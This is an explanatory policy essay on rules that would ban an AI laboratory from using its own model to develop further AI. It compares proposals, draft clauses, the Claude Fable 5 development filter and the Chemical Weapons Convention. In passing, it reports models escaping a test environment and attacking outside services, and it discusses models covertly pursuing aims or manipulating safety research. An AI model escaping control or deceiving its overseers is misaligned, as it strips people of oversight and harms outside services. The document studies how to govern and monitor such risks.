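# Banning the use of an AI model for AI development inside the laboratory that built it, and checking that the ban is kept

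## What is the rule, and who has asked for it?

An end-use restriction lets someone hold and use a thing but forbids using it for one or more purposes. Governments have long written such rules for chemicals and exported machinery. In 2026 a few people proposed one for artificial intelligence (AI), under which the company that built an AI model could keep, sell and run it but not use it to build more AI. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced a two-week version of the rule for its own staff. Statutes that touch on companies' internal use of AI require reports about it but do not ban it.

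An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training changes the parameters to improve the outputs, and for the strongest models it takes thousands of specialised chips. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question, without changing the parameters. It also covers agent sessions, in which a model works on one continuous task, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The model reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the errors and tries again. The chips running the model are doing inference throughout, even when the code it writes is later used to train another model.

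AI development is the research and engineering that produce new or better models. It includes experiments, training code, data, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. People do this work, and increasingly models do too. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model for any purpose, including AI development. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) limits the term to systems that only the developer can use. A wider definition suits a rule about purposes better, because a company's own researchers can also use a model that it sells to the public.

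The rule, then: a laboratory may build, keep, sell and run a model, but nobody there may use that model to develop further AI.

Under the rule, a laboratory may not use its AI model to help build the next one. A laboratory of two thousand people with one strong model may still use it to answer customers' questions about their bills, check the payroll, draft leases and write code for the company's phone app, and may still rent it to other firms. The laboratory may also keep building its next model with its own researchers and chips, but nobody may have the present model write training code for its successor, run experiments on how to mix the training data, write practice problems for the successor to learn from, or grade the successor's answers.

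Permitted and forbidden uses of the model can look alike in practice. An engineer might ask the model in the morning why the payroll export drops overtime for the Dublin office, and in the afternoon why a training run for the next model keeps crashing. Both times, the model reads some code, finds the fault, runs a test and proposes a fix. The rule permits the first session but forbids the second, although they differ only in purpose.

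### Four strengths of the rule

People who argue about such a rule often have different versions in mind. A full ban covers every model the laboratory has and every use of one in AI development, down to the autocomplete in a researcher's code editor. It is harsh, but the test for a breach is simple, because any AI help on the next model counts as one.

A top-model ban covers only the strongest model. Researchers use the previous one instead, or one they rent, so how much the ban hinders them depends on how far the best model is ahead of the next. The ban can also have an end date, after which researchers can use the strongest model too.

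A quota permits the use up to a limit, such as a number of agent sessions a week or a share of the chips that run experiments under a model's direction. Enforcing it requires measuring that use. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting by leading laboratories of the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, so a regulator who wanted a quota would start without a baseline.

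The loosest rule is a human-direction rule, which bans AI development by models that work without people in charge. A researcher may give the model any task, as long as people choose the goals and judge the results. What the rule bans depends on what counts as direction. A researcher who approves three hundred code changes in a morning is present but may not be directing the work.

### Why restrict a use and leave the model alone?

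A ban on creating the model would be easier to police than a restriction on its use. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) judge it much easier to check whether someone is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, such as research towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task). A restriction on use therefore needs a reason good enough to justify the harder inspection.

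The main reason to ban only this use is that most of what people want from a model has nothing to do with building the next one. The laboratory's payroll office can keep using the model, and so can customers such as hospitals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, includes among its criteria that policy should target only AI development that could do serious and irreversible harm, and should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.

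The worry also concerns a use of AI. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build still better AI. If this loop runs fast, people may lose the ability to understand or check what it produces. Sarma and colleagues note a security risk as well, since a model that does research inside a laboratory has insider access to the laboratory's code, data and other models, and someone who corrupted that model could quietly shape its successors. Stix and colleagues worry that a model could covertly pursue its own aims while doing the laboratory's research. Both dangers have been more than speculation since July 2026, when, as IFP recounts, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. A ban on this use would deny such a model the chance to work on the next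 one.

Scher and colleagues concede that once someone has trained an AI that can automate much of AI development, limits on training are no longer enough and governments must also control inference. The choice then is to restrict how the model is used or to switch it off.

Some figures suggest the laboratory would lose a great deal under the ban. Anthropic said publicly in June 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged and that its engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as they had a few years before, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. But code is an input to research, so writing eight times as much of it doesn't necessarily make discoveries come eight times as fast.

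A better measure came in November, when METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported on Anthropic after extensive access to the company. It found that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a passage Dean Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*. If AI help explained all of that doubling, a full ban would halve the laboratory's pace, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Ball reports that sceptics pointed out that Anthropic had redacted much of the data, and that its spending on computing power was growing even faster than its models' abilities. IFP adds that independent measurements by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent speed-up across the industry as of August 2026. A full ban would therefore slow the laboratory by somewhere between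 a small amount and half, and nobody outside the laboratories can narrow that range much.

### The proposals

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, gave the simplest version of the rule in a Twitter thread that Willison (2026) copied to his blog on 10 June 2026. The laboratory with the top-ranked model must agree not to use it for work on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), and everyone else should have access to it. This is a top-model ban, which binds one company at a time. Howard aimed it at Anthropic, which he said had the top-ranked model, used it for its own frontier research and obstructed outsiders who tried to do the same. Howard himself would rather open recursive self-improvement to everybody than slow it. But he argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should, to be consistent, start by keeping that model away from its own researchers.

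In November, Anthropic announced that it would immediately try a limited form of the rule. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposes principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the pledge as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Work on safety and security may continue during the wait if the company has found the model safe to use internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend.

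This is fully an end-use restriction, and it binds a laboratory's own staff, but it is voluntary and brief. Häggström supposes six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off; with a 14-day wait for each, the waits would total 84 days. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work.

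Under the 60-day wait in Amodei's proposed law, a laboratory that develops models fast enough could never use its strongest model for capabilities research. Suppose it finishes a frontier model every 48 days, the gap between two Anthropic releases, on 22 September and 9 November 2026. (Release dates are a rough stand-in, since the pledge counts from the end of training.) A 14-day wait would keep each model out of capabilities research for less than a third of the time it is the laboratory's strongest. A 60-day wait would end 12 days after a stronger model had replaced the first, and the stronger model would by then be under its own wait.

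The other proposals resemble an end-use restriction but don't quite contain one. The closest is a November 2025 treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. Its Article VIII restricts research that would bring superintelligence materially closer or make the treaty harder to verify. The restrictions cover better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training over unmonitored sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would class each restricted activity as Controlled or Banned. Governments would monitor Controlled activities and open them to review. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

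Article VIII bans certain research, whether a person or an AI model does it. Using a model for Banned research would therefore be a breach, so the article implies an end-use restriction, but it also covers research done without a model. The ban is this broad because continued research would weaken the draft's limits on training by reducing the computation needed to build a capable model. The draft prohibits training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for those above 10^22. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10^24 operations would take about 4 × 10^21 after five years (a reduction by a factor of 3^5, or 243), which is below the threshold for approval.

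IFP's report of August 2026 offers a milder idea, which it calls "pacing". Pacing begins with thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. When a laboratory passes a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move chips and staff from that work to selling and applying existing AI, or to research that would make further automation safer. Like a quota, pacing is meant to shrink a use that has grown too large, but it forbids nothing. IFP expects that AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does now. Most of the report's 23 recommendations are preparatory, such as reporting duties, a data centre built to allow full verification, and money for the government's AI testing centre.

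IFP was answering an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which staff of the leading companies published in late July 2026. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the text and counts 1,224 signatures at publication; IFP later put the number above 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. It had to be, because the signatories disagree about whether to slow down at all. The letter contains no restriction on any use, but it is evidence that many of the people such a rule would bind want someone to work out how a rule could function.

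Politicians have mostly used stronger language. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Representative Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. The bill could ban either a kind of system or a way of using one, and each ban would need different inspectors. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a 28 September statement for the campaigning organisation Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have written a bill that would ban the model itself, by permanently outlawing superintelligent AI. Casar renewed his call for the bill after Amodei's essay, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.

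### Does the frontier stop "by definition"?

The frontier is the level of the best model anywhere, and it advances whenever anyone trains a better one. Howard was wrong to claim that, by definition, it does not advance under his rule, because the rule only stops one laboratory from using its own model for AI development.

The leading laboratory's researchers still have their own ideas and chips. People advanced AI for years before models could help them much, and if Epoch's figures are right, that help had still not sped up the industry's progress by the summer of 2026. Howard's wording covers only the top-ranked model, so the researchers may also use the second-best one, by going back to the top model's predecessor or renting a rival's. Outside firms have full access to the top model, so the researchers could even pay one to do the research and send back the results.

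Howard wants everyone else to have the top model, and his complaint about Anthropic implies that he wants rivals to have it for frontier research too. The second-place lab would then gain the best research tool available just as the leading lab stopped using it for research.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leading laboratory scores 100 on a scale of capability and the runner-up 94, and that a laboratory gains 2 points a month with the top model's help and 1.5 with the second-best model's. If the leader keeps its model to itself, it reaches 124 after a year. Under Howard's rule, the leader gains 18 points and the runner-up gains 24, so both reach 118, and the frontier advances at three quarters of its former speed. From then on the two trade places, because whichever laboratory moves ahead loses the use of the top model and the other gains it. The loop of self-improvement therefore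 continues, but through two companies instead of one.

So the rule slows the frontier somewhat, and how much depends on the gap between the best model and the next. The example gives much stronger support to Howard's other claim, that the rule avoids a dangerous imbalance of power, because the runner-up closes a six-point gap in a year, which is close to what he wants.

Even so, a laboratory could avoid the rule, which binds whoever ranks first, by keeping its best model off the market and out of the tests. Stix and colleagues already expected competition to push companies to keep their strongest systems for internal use, and Howard's rule would give them another reason to do so.

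Even banning every laboratory from using AI models for AI development would not stop frontier AI from advancing, because people would continue the work themselves. Stopping it would require limits on training, which Scher and colleagues propose.

### The case against any such rule

Safety research may suffer most from a ban. Much of it would ordinarily count as AI development, since it involves training, testing and changing models. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety, where the company's models achieved a 97 percent improvement, against 23 percent for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. One experiment by an interested party proves little about the field, but if the result is even roughly typical, a full ban would rule out the fastest way available to do safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt that this loss is as serious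 as it sounds. They argue that early systems able to do such research may fail at the hard problems or may not be trustworthy enough to be given them. Anthropic's answer is to exempt safety work. This keeps the benefit, but it also lets any researcher who wants to use the model label the request as safety work.

The advantage a ban gives to laboratories that do not comply is harder to fix. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) names the problem in its title. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but would lose by slowing alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. A ban on one use would slow development less than a pause, so the lead would last longer, but it would still shrink. The laboratory that best hid a breach would also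 gain the most from it, because its rivals would have given up the help it kept.

Ball, who works at OpenAI and wrote *Iron Makes Iron* in a personal capacity, attacks the aim itself. He argues that using AI to improve AI is a long-standing practice in the field, and that fear of a runaway loop is turning a narrow danger into a reason to treat the whole practice as pathological. He accepts that AI could come to control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, and he supports laws worldwide to prevent this. His objection is strong against a full ban but does not undermine the human-direction rule, which he in effect asks for.

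Others reject the rule as too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, more than the American lead over China allows. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal. On that view, even a full ban is not enough, because the laboratory's staff would still be building the next model without AI help.

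## Where does AI development end and ordinary use begin?

Every version of the rule must distinguish AI development from the rest of the laboratory's work. A drafter can do this by the task given to the model, the person or team asking, where the output goes, or what the output does for a later model. These tests classify a lot of everyday work differently, and an inspector would need different evidence for each.

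Six requests serve as test cases. In each, someone at a laboratory under a full ban wants help from the company's own model.

- Bug fix: an engineer on the training team wants to repair a fault that keeps crashing the next model's training run.
- Inference kernel: an engineer on the product team wants a faster kernel (a small program that does one of the basic calculations on a chip), so that answering customers costs less.
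- Safety evaluation: a safety researcher wants the model to write and grade a test of whether the next model would help someone make a biological weapon.
- Synthetic data: the data team wants 100,000 maths problems with worked solutions, for the next model to learn from.
- Drug discovery: the company's chemists want to train a small model that predicts which molecules will stick to a certain protein.
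- Literature summary: a researcher on the training team wants a digest of forty published papers on how to mix training data.

### Four draft clauses

A clause that defines the ban by task could read: "Nobody may use the model to write or repair training code, run training experiments, produce training data, or write or grade evaluations, for any AI model." An inspector would have to establish what the model did in each session, often from the transcript, which is the stored record of instructions, outputs and tool calls. It wouldn't matter who asked or why. But people can split a banned task into pieces that look harmless. If an engineer asks for a quick way to sort a long list of numbers and pastes the answer into the training code, the transcript shows only a question about sorting.

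A clause about people could read: "Nobody on the research, training, data or evaluation teams may use the model for any work." The inspector would need to know who belongs to those teams and whose account opened each session, but would not need to understand the work. This clause is the easiest to check but the least precise, since it would stop a training researcher from using the model even to fill in a travel claim. The laboratory could also get round it by moving an engineer to a team with another name, or by having a colleague on the product team make requests for her. When one program starts an agent session in another, no person has made the request, so the laboratory would have to name someone responsible for each such session.

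The third clause restricts where the model's output may be used: "No output of the model may enter the code, data or settings from which anyone trains another AI model, or the test results by which anyone chooses between versions of one." The inspector would trace each piece of the training code and data back to its source. That would catch the sorting trick, but it would miss ideas, because a researcher can read the model's suggestion and type the change herself. An innocent session can also lead to a breach months later. If the model answers a customer's question in March and the data team copies the conversation into a training set in June, the breach happens in June, and the customer had no part in it.

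The last clause bans uses by their effect: "Nobody may use the model in a way that materially speeds up or improves a later frontier model." It comes closest to what people fear about recursive self-improvement, but an inspector could hardly ever apply it. She would have to establish how good the later model would have been, and when it would have arrived, without the help. The laboratory would need to build the model twice, or compare teams working with and without AI, and the answer would come after the damage was done. "Materially" is also hard to judge, because small gains add up. Suppose the model makes a thousand fixes that each save half a working day. None of them is material alone, but together they save 500 working days, or about two years of one engineer's time. In the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a technical body turns the "materially closer" test into a list of activities,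 which then serves as a task clause.

A drafter could instead draw the line by what the user intended, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion does for toxic chemicals. But an inspector would still need these four kinds of facts as evidence of the intention.

### Six cases, four answers

| Case | By task | By person | By destination | By effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix in training code | Breach | Breach | Breach | Depends on the bug |
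| Faster inference kernel for customers | No breach | No breach | No breach until the training team adopts it | Probable breach |
| Safety evaluation | Breach | Breach | Depends on who uses the results | Probably no breach |
| Synthetic training data | Breach | Breach | Breach | Probable breach |
| Small model for drug discovery | Breach | No breach | Breach | No breach |
| Summary of published papers | No breach | Breach | No breach | Usually no breach |

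Only the synthetic data gets more or less the same answer throughout. Training on such data is also established practice. Anthropic trained its Claude Fable 5 model partly on data generated by other models, according to the *System Card* (2026) it published with the model.

The kernel is the hardest case because the same code can serve both customers and researchers. In reinforcement learning, one stage of training, a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Making those attempts is inference, so a kernel that makes inference more efficient for customers also makes training more efficient. The kernel could easily help the next model more than the bug fix does. The task and person clauses don't cover it, and the destination clause covers it only when the training team copies the code.

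The drug-discovery case counts as a breach only because the ban is carelessly worded. The task clause covers "any AI model" and the destination clause "another AI model", so both include a tool that doesn't concern people who worry about runaway self-improvement. If the drafter writes "general-purpose AI model" instead, the case breaches neither clause. This opens a smaller gap, since a laboratory could develop a training method on narrow models and then apply it to a general one. An inspector could at least ask why a chemistry group needs so many narrow models.

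The rule probably has to allow help like the digest of papers. A good summary might point the researcher to a better data mix, which could help more than many bug fixes, but it leaves nothing in the training code. Only the person clause covers it, and that clause also bans the travel claim. Policing everything researchers read would be too heavy a burden when nobody can measure the value of the help it would stop.

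The best basis for a rule is therefore the task clause, limited to general-purpose models and extended to any code used both to train models and to serve customers. With that extension, the kernel is a breach if the training team uses the same code, but some product engineers lose AI help. The other tests are still useful. Tasks should be chosen for the list by their expected effects. An inspector can use team membership to decide where to look first, and can find disguised tasks by tracing outputs back from the training code.

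### A ready-made list

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) defines "privileged tasks" as those that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. It lists AI research and development, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, maintaining the core systems for developing and deploying models, and research on safety and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers want).

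This list covers the first four cases in the table, including the kernel, which counts as deployment infrastructure or machine learning engineering. The other two are arguable. Training a drug-discovery model is machine learning engineering but hardly shapes the laboratory's AI research, and a digest of papers is research that may or may not shape the laboratory's work.

Charnock and colleagues wrote the definition to decide what laboratories should report, and a broad definition suits that purpose. They want outsiders to know how much freedom models have inside a company, whether or not the company also sells those models. If the definition covers too much, the laboratory writes an extra paragraph, but a ban that broad would take the model away from people doing harmless work. A drafter who borrowed the list would have to shorten it, starting with the upkeep of deployment systems that have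 nothing to do with training.

They also want laboratories to disclose which internal uses they prohibit, such as deploying code without human involvement, viewing customer data unsupervised, and gaining access to clusters of AI chips. These prohibitions limit which systems and data a model may access, which is often easier to check than the purpose of its work. But a model with no access to a cluster can still write a training script for an employee to run.

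### Should safety research be exempt?

A ban with no exemption for safety research would hinder the people who test the next model for dangers as much as the people who build it. But an exemption is hard to word, because safety research and ordinary AI development are often the same activity. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5 and its restricted twin, Mythos 5, lists four examples of the company's own use of Mythos 5. Staff had it investigate a new direction for steering a model, translate the prompts of a safety evaluation, add an opt-in setting for two tools in the Claude Code product, and harden a pipeline that evaluates agents. The product setting is ordinary use, and the translation is safety work. The other two could be safety work or ordinary AI development. Steering, which means adjusting a model's internal activity to change its behaviour, can make a model more honest or just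 more useful, and a pipeline that tests agents for bad behaviour can also test whether they are becoming more capable.

Charnock and colleagues warn that an untrustworthy model could manipulate safety research. A broad exemption for this research would let such a model keep doing the work people rely on to judge whether its successors are safe.

The worst exemption would be one that researchers could claim by labelling a session as safety work, because an inspector would then have to judge their motives. A narrower exemption could let the model write and grade tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, provided that the detailed results go only to the people who decide on release and to outside reviewers. The training team would learn that its model had failed, and roughly how, but would not get the questions to train on. An inspector could check this by looking at who can open the files.

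An exemption limited to testing leaves out research on how to train safer models, which may be the more valuable half of safety work. That research is AI development however the rule is worded. The laboratory could ask an outside body to approve each such project in advance, and the inspector would compare sessions with the approved description. Approval would be slow, and some approved work would still advance capabilities, because a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product. Still, combining the narrow exemption with approved projects seems better than exempting all safety research or none of it. It keeps AI help for testing, where the need is clearest, and does not rely on researchers' own accounts of their reasons.

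### Claude Fable 5 and the hidden safeguard

Anthropic has tried on a large scale to restrict the use of a model for AI development, though only by its customers. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 has the same parameters as Mythos 5, which the company offered only to vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards. These rely on classifiers, automatic filters that sort requests by subject. The classifiers look for hacking, dangerous biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a stronger one's output. The fourth subject was "frontier LLM development". An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that Claude is.

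Section 1.5 of the system card gave three examples of work this safeguard covered: building pretraining pipelines (the systems for a model's first and longest training stage), building infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. In the original text, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic said it worried about speeding up AI development in general, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It worried particularly about helping other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade customers to develop competing models with Claude, and the company argued that a technical barrier would also stop those most willing to break the terms.

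When Fable refused to help with hacking, it passed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. For AI development, Anthropic chose to hide the intervention. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the card's statement that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable would still answer, but less well. The methods Anthropic listed were altering the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, and fine-tuning a small set of parameters. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. It expected little effect on the model's behaviour apart from making it less useful for developing frontier LLMs, according to the end of the card's section, reproduced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (thezvi).

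Critics reacted within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects complaints from open-source researchers, former Anthropic staff and AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the secret loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, then at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, wrote that the "secret sabotage" would give weight to the charge that AI safety is a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that becomes "a bit dumb" when a researcher on Alzheimer's disease reaches the AI part of the project, which is the same problem as in the drug-discovery case. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that other critics feared for academics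 who test models or do AI research in the public interest. None of them could tell whether a poor answer came from the safeguard or from an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic changed the policy on 10 June, the day after the release. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as with hacking and biology, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until it gets through, so the safeguard has to cover more ground and blocks more innocent requests. A hidden one gives no such feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly and release it quickly. Anthropic called the decision to hide it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

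The revised section 1.5, dated 11 June, keeps the three examples and the motive but drops the estimate of 0.03 percent. Anthropic now says the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI development and research, and admits that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. A customer whose request triggers the filter still gets help with AI development, but from an older model, so for outsiders the safeguard now works much like a top-model ban.

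### What became of it

Later models kept the safeguard, although this is easy to miss in the system cards. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, mentions only biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted fields. But Anthropic's help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, also lists frontier LLM development for Fable 5.1, naming distributed training, chip design and kernels for certain non-standard chips. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, Opus 5 took over the tasks in frontier LLM development. Anthropic's instructions for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, still had a refusal category called "frontier_llm" in late November.

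Little is known about the filter's errors. Anthropic warns that harmless machine learning work can set it off. The company charges customers for requests that the filter stops before the model produces any output, and its stated reason is that, as of September 2026, it had measured low volumes of false positives (harmless requests that get flagged) in this category. The help page lists the category among those with the lowest false positive rates. Neither source gives a number, and a filter that rarely flags anything will produce few false positives even if many of its flags are wrong. For example, if it flags 300 requests in a million and 100 of them are harmless, errors are rare, but a third of the flags are wrong. Anthropic has published nothing about how many forbidden requests get through.

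Complaints about Fable's filters are easier to find, but they mostly concern all the filters together. Goldman reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". thezvi relays in *Claude Opus 5* that the filters fired on 42 percent of FrontierBench, a technical benchmark, with Fable 5 and on 5 percent with Opus 5. These figures can't be compared with the 0.03 percent for a single filter, but they show that the firing rate varies greatly with how the company sets the filters and can be very high on demanding technical work.

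### Why the case does not carry over to the laboratory

Fable's safeguard bound Anthropic's customers but not Anthropic, as Howard complained. The refusal category now refers to "competing AI models", and Anthropic's next model doesn't compete with Anthropic. In effect, the safeguard depends on who is asking rather than on the task.

The filter is also much narrower than a ban on AI development. Of the six cases, the bug fix would probably trigger it if the bug were in distributed training code, and the kernel might if the chip were unusual. The safety evaluation, the maths problems, the digest of papers and the drug-discovery model resemble none of the published examples, although Fable's separate biology filter blocks a good deal of drug design for other reasons.

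The biggest difference between customers' use and use inside the laboratory is how common the forbidden work is. Very few of Anthropic's customers build frontier models, but much of the work inside the company is building them, and Claude writes most of the code the company merges. The table applies the same filter to both. It takes 0.03 percent as the true share of AI development among customers' requests. For illustration, it assumes that the share inside the laboratory is one half, and that the filter catches 90 percent of AI development and wrongly flags one in 10,000 other requests.

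| In a million requests | From customers | From laboratory staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI development | 300 | 500,000 |
| Correct flags | 270 | 450,000 |
| Missed AI development | 30 | 50,000 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 50 |

The filter flags 370 customer requests, more than a quarter of them wrongly. Inside the laboratory, it flags 45 percent of all requests and is almost always right, but it misses 50,000 uses that the rule forbids.

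Wrong flags would be far more common inside the laboratory than the table suggests. Anthropic explains that its filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so material the user never typed can cause a block. An engineer fixing a payroll export at an AI laboratory might have training code in a nearby folder, while an engineer doing the same work at a bakery has none on her computer. If the filter wrongly flagged one in 20 of the laboratory's permitted requests, it would block 25,000 permitted requests in every million requests overall.

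Whether a laboratory could install such a filter on its internal copies is partly an engineering problem, but the numbers already limit how much the filter could help an inspector. Flags are rare enough among customers to investigate, but so common among staff that they don't help identify who broke the ban. The staff breaches that matter are in the requests the filter lets through. Customers complain when the filter wrongly blocks them, as they did in June, but a researcher has no reason to report a forbidden request that the filter misses.

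## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention show about banning a purpose?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states, bans a purpose without banning most substances, because many poisons also have ordinary industrial uses. Chlorine, for example, is used to disinfect drinking water and make plastics, but armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has checked compliance since the treaty took effect. Drafters of a rule on what a laboratory may do with its model can borrow some of the treaty's wording, but should also look at where its inspections failed.

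### The general purpose criterion

Article II, paragraph 1(a) of the Convention, in the text that OPCW publishes, defines every toxic chemical and the ingredients for making it as chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Diplomats call this rule the general purpose criterion. Under paragraph 2, a chemical is toxic if its chemical action on living things can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Paragraph 9 permits peaceful purposes such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also permits protection against chemical weapons, military uses that do not depend on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

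The ban therefore needs no complete list of poisons. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the definition is broad so that it also covers unknown and future chemicals. It also covers known chemicals that are missing from the treaty's lists, such as epibatidine, a lethal toxin from a South American frog. Chemists have also made epibatidine since the 1990s in the hope of finding a painkiller. In February 2026 five European governments announced that they had found it in samples from the body of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) explains that any toxic chemical, natural or synthetic, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill or harm people.

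A rule about intention alone would be nearly impossible to inspect, since a government can always claim to mean well. The words about types and quantities give the inspector something to check. Suppose a defence laboratory says that it keeps sarin, a nerve gas, to test gas masks. Five grams would be consistent with that claim but five hundred kilograms would not, and the inspector could say so without knowing the laboratory's intentions. The type of chemical can also show that a claim is false. The U.S. government's example is that police can't use nerve gas to capture escaping prisoners, even though law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

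The test can show that a stated purpose is false, but passing it doesn't prove the purpose is true, because five grams of sarin might still be meant for a murder. The test is also less useful when honest users need a lot of the chemical. If someone diverts 100 kilograms of a waterworks' 20 tonnes of chlorine to make a weapon, the stock is half a percent short, which a leaking valve or a bookkeeping error could explain just as well.

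### Lists, thresholds and visits

The OPCW can't monitor every toxic chemical, so an annex to the treaty sorts the most worrying ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains substances such as sarin and ricin, which have been used as weapons or easily could be, and which have few other uses. A state may have them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals are made in bulk by industry. A fourth category covers factories that make large amounts of other organic chemicals (carbon compounds), because a factory that makes harmless chemicals may have the equipment to make dangerous ones.

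Each state declares its plants and their output every year, and OPCW sends inspectors to some of the plants. The table gives the treaty's thresholds for declaring a site and the 2024 figures from OPCW (2025). The last column gives the average number of years between visits to a site, calculated as the number of sites open to inspection divided by the number of visits in the year. The real intervals vary because OPCW is more likely to choose some sites than others.

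| Category | Example | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average years between visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, or any amount for protective work | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and mustard gas | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 374 | 10 | 37 |
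| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 a year in 2024 and 2025. It planned 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but the Director-General warned in March 2026 that travel costs and poor security might prevent it from completing the 2026 programme.

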